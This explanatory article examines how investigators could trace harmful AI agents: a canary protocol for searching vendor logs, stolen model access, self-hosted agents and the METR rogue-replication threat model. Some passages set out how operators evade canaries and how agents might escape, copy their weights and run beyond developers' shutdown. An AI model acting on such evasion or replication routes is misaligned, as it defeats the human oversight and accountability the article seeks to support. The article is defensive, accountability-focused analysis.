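The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep some logs for longer. Systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants, will have to record events automatically. The companies that supply or use these systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

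The logging duties depend on what a system does, so they wouldn't normally cover an agent that rents servers or orders ordinary goods. They also don't require every model vendor to keep every customer's calls for six months.

### How the canary protocol works

Even if the logs still exist, the vendor has to find the right session in them. The canary protocol that Chocron and colleagues propose for this involves five parties:

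- The vendor hosts the model and logs each call under an account.
- The operator holds that account and controls the agent's instructions, tools and other software.
- The agent reads content from outside and sends some version of it to the model.
- The victim experiences or notices the harm and reports it.
- The authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, plants the canaries and asks the vendor to search for them.

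An exact-text canary is an unusual string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. It is easy to find, but it is lost if the agent's software summarises the message or a speech-recognition program mishears the code. A semantic canary is a property of the content, such as a caller's angry tone or the subject of a web page. It can survive a change of wording, but many other sessions may have the same property. The authority therefore plants several semantic canaries and looks for sessions with that combination.

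The protocol has four steps:

1. The authority draws up a list of signals that would seem natural in the setting. It secretly picks k of them at random and works them into content that the agent will read.
2. The authority notes when the agent read the content. It sends the k signals and a narrow time window to every participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window. A session matches if it contains at least m of the k signals.
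4. The vendor ranks the matching sessions. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or pass the results to the authority for an investigation or legal process.

The authority has to put the signal into the agent's input because only the vendor can connect a session with an account. Watermarking instead marks the model's output by leaving a statistical pattern in the text it writes. This may show which model wrote a threatening email, but thousands of accounts could have been using that model.

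A victim may already have planted a canary by accident. Chocron and colleagues count any piece of the agent's input as a canary if it is long enough and unique within the time window. In the earlier example of an agent ordering a device, the vendor could later search for the shop's order number, even though nobody suspected anything at the time. A unique file name or error code on an attacked server could also serve as a canary.

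### Choosing how many signals must match

Suppose the authority plants nine semantic signals, and each also occurs naturally in 10% of sessions. The vendor has 100,000 other sessions in the time window. If the signals occur independently, the expected number of false matches is:

$$100{,}000 \times \sum_{i=m}^{9} \binom{9}{i}(0.1)^i(0.9)^{9-i}$$

The agent's software may also lose some signals before they reach the model. The last column of the table assumes that each planted signal has a 90% chance of reaching the model and being detected, again independently.

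| Signals required | Signals that can be lost | Expected false matches | Chance of finding the right session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 89 | 99.9% |
| 6 of 9 | 3 | 6 | 99.2% |
| 7 of 9 | 2 | 0.3 | 94.7% |
| 8 of 9 | 1 | 0.008 | 77.5% |

If the vendor requires six matches, it will almost certainly find the right session, along with about six wrong ones. If it requires eight, a false match is very unlikely, but it will miss the right session more than a fifth of the time. Six matches could be enough for a vendor that only wants to review suspicious accounts, but a court identifying a suspect should be much more cautious.

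Real signals aren't independent. For example, an angry caller may also be more likely to interrupt and to ask for a manager. In a test with conversations, Chocron and colleagues found that 0.20% of unmarked conversations matched at least six of nine signals. Among 100,000 sessions, that would be about 200 false matches instead of six. Some of the difference may be because their signals were more or less common than 10%. A vendor would therefore have to measure the false-match rate on its own traffic.

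### How well the protocol performed

The researchers tested the protocol in three settings:

| Setting | Marked content | Unmarked content used to count false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Synthetic twelve-turn conversations with planted writing patterns | 180,000 conversations |
| Web pages | Signals planted in pages from a set of 10,000 from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | About 200,000 pages |
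| Cyberattacks | An agent trying to solve 15 hacking exercises | 150 attempts |

When the operator didn't interfere, the vendor's search for exact-text canaries found every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in the hacking exercises. Some codes planted on web pages disappeared during ordinary processing. When another model extracted the page's content first, the most durable codes still survived more than 60% of the time.

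The results for semantic canaries depended more on the setting. For each result in the table below, the authority planted five signals. The last two columns show the results when the operator's software reworded all incoming content, and when it also knew the full list of possible signals and tried to change any it found.

| Setting | Signals required | Found with no evasion | False matches | Found after rewording | Found after targeted changes |
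|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

The detection rates are high, but searching many sessions would also produce many false matches. At a false-match rate of 10.6%, 100,000 ordinary web sessions would produce 10,600 wrong candidates. Requiring all five signals cut the rate to 2.0%, which would produce 2,000 wrong candidates, but the search then found only 86.3% of the marked pages. Planting seven signals and requiring six cut false matches to 0.23%, or about 230 in 100,000, but detection fell to 76.7%.

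A match on semantic canaries alone would justify a closer look at an account, but it would not prove that the account was behind the action. An investigator could compare the times of the candidate sessions with those of the agent's other actions, or plant a second set of signals if the agent was still active.

The figures for cyberattacks are the least certain because there were only 28 marked attempts at this setting, of which the search found 27 (96.4%). In both the web and cyberattack tests, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The researchers didn't compare examples of equal length.

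#### The cost of avoiding a match

Chocron and colleagues argue that an operator can avoid semantic canaries only by damaging the information the agent needs. Their tests broadly support this. In conversations with nine planted signals, targeted changes to the messages reduced detection from 100.0% to 84.7%, but they also made the messages more than twice as long on average and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers.

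That detection rate is for a lenient search, however. In the fuller results for nine signals, the vendor found 92% of the changed conversations when it required two matches, but only 47% when it required four. Requiring fewer matches makes the search harder to evade, but it also returns more innocent sessions.

The operator could also discard any content that seems to contain too many possible signals. Because the operator doesn't know which signals the authority picked, the agent would have to discard much ordinary content too. To avoid every match at the strict settings the researchers tested, the agent would have had to discard 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of web pages and 42.7% of hacking attempts. A scammer would probably find that too great a loss, though an operator whose agent needs to succeed only occasionally might accept it.

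The effect on a hacking agent's performance is harder to estimate. The agent solved 46% of exercises with no canaries or interference. When an operator made targeted changes, it solved 17% with six signals planted and 9% with seven. But with canaries planted and no evasion, it solved 50% in one version of the test and 21% in another. With so few attempts, much of the variation may be chance.

#### The cost of searching

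Searching for exact text takes little computation. The researchers timed searches of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, and the time rose in proportion to the number of sessions. At that rate, searching 100,000 sessions would take about eight times as long as searching 13,000. Searching by token, the unit in which models process text, was about twice as fast as searching letter by letter.

The size of the vendor's search depends on how many sessions were active in the time window, not on the size of the whole log. If the authority knows to within a minute when the agent read a canary, the vendor has far fewer sessions to search than if the authority knows only the day.

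Searching for semantic canaries takes more computation, because the vendor has to run a classifier on every session in the window. One version uses the model's internal activity, which the vendor would have to store for a short time. The timing test covered only exact text, so it doesn't show how long a semantic search would take at a large vendor.

### What the protocol needs

#### Contact with the agent

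The authority has to put its signals where the agent will read them, which is easiest if the agent is already talking to someone. For example, a scam victim can let the police write the next reply to the agent. If the agent chooses where to go, the authority has to predict where it will go next from what it has done so far. If the prediction is wrong, the agent won't read the signals, but no one else will come under suspicion.

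If the agent acts once and never returns, the authority cannot plant anything and must rely on text the agent has already read, such as the shop's order number. If that text appeared on a public page, it may lead to the wrong session, because other people's agents could have read it too. Showing each visitor a different code avoids this problem.

#### The vendor's cooperation

The authority often won't know which vendor to ask. It can send the same request to all of them, but if any vendor ignores it, finding no match doesn't show that no vendor was involved. An agent that switches between vendors, as MJ Rathbun did, may also leave signals in more than one company's logs.

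OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records without any planted signals, but OpenAI was examining its own agents. A vendor asked to search thousands of paying customers' sessions has to consider its reputation for privacy and may want a court order first.

In the United States, such an order might resemble a reverse keyword warrant, which requires a search engine to identify everyone who searched for certain words. Privacy groups object that these warrants expose the records of many people who are not suspects. In 2023, Colorado's Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use evidence from one because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not rule that all such warrants are lawful. A canary search may be easier to defend because it has a narrower time window and can use a random code that no innocent person would type. A semantic search would be harder to defend if it produced hundreds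 of false matches.

#### Protection against abusive requests

Anyone who can plant text and get an answer from the vendor could use the protocol to identify people who have done nothing wrong. A company might put a code on its website and ask the vendor which customer's agent had read it. That customer could be a journalist or a competitor comparing prices.

Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit how many each authority can make, and record them for audit. The search would run inside the vendor's systems, so the authority wouldn't see unrelated sessions. These protections are sensible, but the protocol allows platforms and infrastructure companies, as well as the police, to act as authorities. Much would depend on who decides whether a request is legitimate. A vendor could reduce the risk by dealing with the account internally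 and disclosing the account holder's name only in response to legal process.

#### A hosted model and an honest account

The protocol doesn't cover self-hosted agents, because no vendor receives their calls. It can cover open-weight models if the operator pays another company to run them, since that company can keep the same kind of log.

Stolen access is a problem even when there is a vendor. In summer 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec captured the instructions of an agent designed to run on other people's AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026). The agent looked for exposed AI services and could use them without paying. The credential thieves that AWS observed similarly used stolen API keys to pay for model calls that helped them steal more.

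If an agent like this reads a canary, the vendor may find the right session, but the account will belong to the person whose key was stolen. The vendor can cancel the key to stop further calls made with it. It may also have the internet address from which the thief used the key, which investigators would then have to trace as they would any other.

### Identifiers attached in advance

Alternatively, agents could carry an identifier from the start. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for infrastructure to identify and authenticate agents so that people can trace their actions. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. A companion report includes "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

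Support from so many people is evidence that experts consider the problem important, but not that the technology works. The Consensus notes that the practices behind its ten principles vary considerably in maturity.

An agent could present an identifying number to each service, and a registry could record who operates the agent. The number would need protection against copying, such as the digital signatures that card networks use for payment requests. Without that protection, it would be no more reliable than the false crawler names that hrbrmstr recorded.

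| | Identifier attached in advance | Canary |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act beforehand | Operator, and usually a registry | Nobody, if the vendor already keeps logs |
| When the service learns something | As soon as the agent arrives | After the vendor has searched |
| What the service has to keep | The identifier and the time | The planted text and the time the agent read it |
| Effect on ordinary operators | They identify their agents to every service or to a registry | None unless their session matches |
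| If the operator doesn't cooperate | The identifier is missing | The search may still succeed |

Identifiers are better suited to accidents. If a price-monitoring agent overloads a website, the website's owner could look up the agent's operator and ask for it to be switched off within minutes, without planting anything or waiting for a vendor. The identifier would also stay in the website's log after the vendor deleted the session.

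Operators who expect trouble have a reason to leave identifiers off their agents. The attacker in the Perplexity case used more than 40 disposable email accounts and about 290 proxy addresses, and is unlikely to have registered its agents under its own name. A company might also leave identifiers off because it fears liability for what its agents do, or because websites block agents they recognise.

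Some people have good reasons for not wanting an agent's actions traced to them. A journalist may not want a company to know that she is collecting its public statements, and a patient may not want every pharmacy to recognise the agent that compares prices for his medicine. A registry that reveals an agent's operator only under legal process would help them, though they would have to trust whoever runs it.

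If services required identifiers for valuable transactions, more operators would accept identifiers. But a service can enforce this only if it can tell an unidentified agent from a person. AWS had moderate confidence about whether a visitor to a decoy was an agent after observing 94 actions, and an agent may need only five or six actions to buy something from a shop.

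## Which AI agents would be hardest to trace?

The hardest agent to trace would run an open-weight model on a hacked computer, finish one job quickly and never need money or goods. No model vendor would have a log of its calls, and the accounts it used would belong to other people. Few useful jobs can be done this way. An agent that has to earn money, pay for servers or keep working for months leaves many more records. North Korean workers using false identities held jobs at US companies for years, but investigators eventually found their American helpers, laptops and payments.

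| Case | What the investigator loses | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted agent | The model vendor's log | Records of the machine's host or internet connection, and files on the machine |
| Stolen account | The link between the account and the operator | The thief's login addresses and times, and the victim's own logs |
| Host that doesn't check its customers | The customer's verified name | The payment and the addresses the customer connected from |
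| Servers in several countries | Any record that expires before a request reaches its holder | Records in cooperating countries, and the payments |
| Agent with no operator | A responsible person at the end of the trail | The agent's accounts and payments, and the history of how it got loose |

### Self-hosted agents

When an agent is self-hosted, no vendor can search for a canary or suspend the account, but the model still has to run on a machine somewhere. If the operator rents that machine, the hosting company has account and payment records. If the machine is in the operator's home, its traffic normally goes through a home internet connection, and the internet provider can often match the IP address to a household. A home machine may therefore be easier to trace than a server rented abroad.

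A self-hosted agent also needs a record of its instructions, the tools it has used and the results. A vendor may delete such a record within a week, but on the operator's machine it stays until the operator deletes it. Investigators who seize the machine may therefore learn more from it than they could from any vendor. Files like these revealed the agents in the Perplexity case.

An AI agent is harder to trace if it runs on a victim's machine. According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, Google suspects that a China-linked espionage group it calls UNC6508 installed an open-weight model in cloud environments the group had already broken into. The model ran on the victims' computing resources and sent no requests to an outside vendor. The cloud host's billing records would lead to the victim, so investigators would have to work out how the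 intruder got in. The group had earlier kept access to some research networks for more than a year.

Google still tentatively linked the activity to a group it was already following, but it named no individual. A newcomer would have no past activity for investigators to link it to.

Open-weight models are capable enough for this case to matter. Hugging Face used one to reconstruct the July intrusion, and a model that can do that could also do demanding work for an intruder.

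### Stolen access to AI models

A stolen account can be worse for an investigator than a missing log, because it points to the wrong party. Criminals steal and resell access to AI models, a practice security researchers call LLMjacking. Google published a report about it on 2 November 2026, based partly on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company.

Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in one day in some of these cases, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*. Some victims' bills reached $1 million before the thieves lost access. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. One thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours.

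That thief was supplying Jet Night, a service that resold the access. Jet Night charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google thinks Jet Night could make a profit at that price only by using stolen keys.

Suppose Ben subscribes to a service like this and his agent attacks a website. Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients, factures à un million* explains how such a request travels:

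1. Ben's agent sends its request to the reseller.
2. The reseller passes it to the model vendor with a key stolen from, say, a retailer.
3. The vendor answers and charges the retailer.

The vendor's log contains the retailer's account and probably the reseller's internet address, so even a successful canary search would lead to the retailer.

The reseller may have better evidence. According to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, these services measure their subscribers' use, which requires some record of who made which calls. Ben also had to pay for his subscription, so there may be a payment record. A criminal reseller is unlikely to answer a subpoena, but police who seized its server might identify many customers at once.

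Heavy use also reveals the theft. Jet Night announced several outages, which Google thinks probably happened because victims discovered the intrusions and cancelled their keys. In several cases the thieves had to switch on AI services that the victim wasn't using, and cloud providers normally record such changes by default.

These figures cover only thefts that victims noticed and reported, so they don't measure how many smaller ones go unnoticed. Thefts do seem to be increasing. Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat intelligence group, said his team saw only a few incidents at the start of 2026 but "a real ecosystem" was now emerging, according to Infor.pl. The average price of an AI service account on criminal forums more than doubled during the year.

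### Careless hosts and long chains

A host that doesn't check its customers' identities can't supply a verified name, but it may still have records of payments and login addresses. An agent that works through several hosts is harder to trace, because an investigator needs a usable record from every one.

Suppose the trail runs through four hosts, and each has an 80% chance of still having the right record and handing it over. If these chances are independent, the investigator has only a 41% chance of reaching the end:

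$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

Now suppose a payment gives the investigator a separate 50% chance of finding the operator. The chance that at least one trail succeeds is about 70%:

$$1-(1-0.41)(1-0.5)\approx 0.70$$

The numbers are invented, but they show why a long chain of servers protects an operator less if the operator had to pay for them. In practice the server and payment trails aren't independent, because someone who takes care to hide a server's location will probably take care with the payment too. The limits of ledger tracing then matter as much as the missing server records.

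A formal request for evidence from another country can take months, and the agent's last host may have deleted its records by then.

### The comparison with North Korean remote workers

North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs abroad to earn money for the government. Many of them pose as Americans. Like an AI agent, such a worker deals with the employer only online, under a name that may belong to someone else. Employers usually send new hires a laptop, so the workers need helpers in the United States to receive it and connect it to the internet. Investigators call a home full of these laptops a laptop farm.

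Several American helpers received prison sentences in 2026. The table combines details from two 2026 Help Net Security articles, *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* and *Helping North Korean IT remote workers is becoming a fast track*.

| Helpers | Period | Scale | What the case uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | About 2021 to October 2024 | More than 100 companies, over $5 million and at least 80 stolen identities | Shell companies, their bank accounts and at least five people hosting laptops |
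| Erick Prince | June 2020 to August 2024 | At least three workers and more than $943,000 in salaries | His company and the transfer of most of the money overseas |
| Matthew Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | At least four companies and more than $250,000 | Employers' laptops at his homes in Nashville |

Prince's part in the scheme lasted more than four years. In the Wangs' case, a worker overseas also gained access to technical data at a US defence contractor. The employers' checks failed partly because each company relied on checks by someone else. In *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026), a researcher at the security company DTEX said that staffing agencies were unknowingly vouching for these workers and claiming to have checked their backgrounds. A cloud host that relies on a bank's identity check takes a similar risk.

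Investigators still traced the equipment and money despite the false names. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced actions in 16 states and the seizure of 29 financial accounts, 21 fraudulent websites and about 200 computers. On 13 October 2026 it announced charges against 14 people, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices, along with operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas (Justice Department, 2026). Prosecutors said the two arrested men had helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*).

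Both of those men were US nationals. Prosecutors also charged Chinese and North Korean nationals, but charging someone abroad is much easier than arresting them. Researchers expect the October raids to disrupt the scheme only briefly, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*. Investigators can find the people and equipment a hidden worker depends on without preventing the worker from starting again.

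The comparison is closest for an agent that tries to hold a job under a false name, because it would also need a laptop, a bank account and a helper. An agent that only rents servers needs no one to receive parcels, so investigators would have no helper to question. The comparison also relies on cases that investigators solved. Nobody knows how many workers were never found, and even in a solved case, an employer paid the wrong person for four years.

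### An agent with no operator

So far, every trail has ended with a person or organisation, even if investigators couldn't reach them. But an agent might have nobody behind it. It could escape from its developer, or earn enough to keep paying for its own hosting after its operator had gone.

Abandonment is probably the most likely way for an agent to end up with no one controlling it, and abandoned agents are the easiest of these to trace. If Ben sets up an agent, puts money in its wallet and forgets about it, the agent may run until the money is gone. Ben no longer controls it, but the server account and the first payment still lead to him.

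METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, describes a more serious possibility, in which a developer loses control of a capable model, perhaps because somebody steals or publishes its parameters or because the model copies itself to outside machines. The copies earn money, buy computing power and use it to run more copies. They then spread across hidden groups of machines so that the authorities can't shut them all down.

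METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. It estimated that agents could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for one kind of email fraud against businesses. It recognised that an AI isn't a legal person and might struggle to buy chips, but thought agents could overcome this. METR built the scenario from estimates and didn't claim that the models of 2024 could carry it out.

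The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested some of the necessary abilities in *RepliBench* in April 2025. It gave five models 20 families of tasks in obtaining resources, copying a model's parameters, installing them on new machines and keeping them running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, but on the hardest versions of only nine. Models could start machines at cloud providers, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

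The scoring was generous because a model passed a task if any of its ten attempts succeeded. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would pass about half the time. Outside a test, a host or bank that had rejected nine of an agent's account applications would have nine records to examine, and perhaps a reason to refuse the tenth.

Models' success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The institute had seen no model try to replicate without being told to, and thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Those results are now a year old, and models have continued to improve.

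More recent evidence comes from a real incident, the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026. OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials and machines, so they never had to pass the identity checks that models had struggled with in the institute's 2025 tests.

They still depended on OpenAI, however, because the model that controlled them ran on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI therefore had the records and could end the test. To keep operating without its developer, an agent would have to copy its model to other machines and keep it running there. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and a transfer of that size may show up in the developer's network records. There appears to be no confirmed public case of an agent that has escaped in this way and supports itself.

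If an AI agent operated without human control, investigators might trace its payments perfectly and reach a wallet that no person controlled. They could still look for the developer that trained the model, the person who last ran it, or whoever let it run unsupervised. This search would be harder if the model were openly published, since thousands of people may have downloaded the same file.

### When no person fits

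Even a complete history of an agent may not show that any person did something wrong, because a careful operator still can't foresee or monitor everything an agent does. An operator may also be dead, bankrupt or in a country whose courts won't help. Arbel and his co-authors therefore think the law needs thick identity, which tells agents apart, as well as thin identity, which ties their actions to people.

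Arbel and colleagues explain the need for thick identity with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does nothing to stop Betty. Similarly, shutting down one copy of a model will not deter another copy with different goals. Even if all the copies share the same goals, shutting one down may do little to deter the rest.

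It is hard to know which situation applies. Copies of an agent can share a model but have different instructions, several companies' models can work as one team, and an agent's model and memory can change until little of the original remains. Some copies exist for only a few minutes. Researchers also can't yet reliably read a model's goals from its parameters, so they have to infer them from behaviour.

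#### A company run by AIs

One proposal is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", owned by people and run by AIs. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. A public registry would list its owner and its public keys, and every action would need a matching digital signature.

The AI in charge would hold the main private key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100 or only reading settings. If an agent with spending permission bought a server, the host would check that permission against the registry without needing to know the owner's name. An investigator could use the signatures to trace the permission back to the A-corp and obtain the name through legal process. This would fill the gaps that ordinary cloud logs leave in the record of delegation.

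The A-corp is also meant to make counting agents unnecessary. A court would fine the A-corp, however many agents were inside it. Because agents need money to pay for computing power, those in charge would have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with agents that had the same goals. An A-corp that shared control with the wrong agents would lose its money and close.

The argument for the registry is stronger than the argument about incentives, because digital signatures and limited permissions already work in ordinary software, while nobody has tried to govern agents by fining a company they run. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. The simulation is some evidence for one step in the argument about incentives, but not for the prediction that A-corps would organise themselves around stable goals.

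#### Agents that don't register

The main difficulty is getting the agents that matter most to register. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its registration, an agent can lie, and some businesses would prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They therefore want the law to require agents to register and businesses to check, with severe penalties for failing to do either.

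Under their plan, people buying things for themselves would face no new checks. An unregistered agent could therefore claim to be a person, and most shops couldn't tell the difference. The rule would be easier to enforce at businesses that already verify their customers, such as banks.

An escaped agent would have no owner to register. Arbel and colleagues expect it to be "effectively unbanked", since companies that sell computing power would prefer customers they could sue. That would make it harder for the agent to buy what it needs, but would do much less to stop an agent that steals computing power. Google's cases show that the market for stolen access is already large.

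### How long the operation lasts

An agent that wants to keep running has to keep taking risks. It needs a working machine every day and usually a payment every month, and any of these can expose it. Suppose each month of activity gives investigators a 5% chance of finding a decisive lead. If the months are independent, their chance of having found one after $n$ months is:

$$1-0.95^n$$

| Length of operation | Chance of a decisive lead |
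|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% |
| 12 months | 46% |
| 50 months, about as long as Prince's | 92% |

The 5% figure is invented, and a real operator might become more careful or more careless over time. But the pattern helps explain how a scheme can pass individual checks for years and still fail. It also applies to METR's scenario, in which thousands of copies earning money and buying computing power would leave records of thousands of accounts and payments.

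Short retention periods matter less while an operation continues. If a host keeps its logs for 30 days, an investigator who starts in the operation's third year cannot get the early logs, but can still get the latest 30 days and ask the host to preserve everything from then on. The investigator may also be able to plant a canary or watch a delivery. None of this is possible once the agent has stopped.

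A short operation can be over before anyone starts trying to trace it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a campaign in which a system of agents took thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud account and ran the campaign from there, so the traffic came from that organisation's addresses. Mandiant later traced the campaign only as far as a suspected criminal with a financial motive.

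Stolen credentials are useful only if somebody uses or sells them, which gives investigators another chance to find the thief. An agent that deletes a company's files, or steals and publishes a document, may have no reason to come back. In that case, investigators have to rely on whatever the victim, the host and the networks between them recorded during the few hours of the attack.
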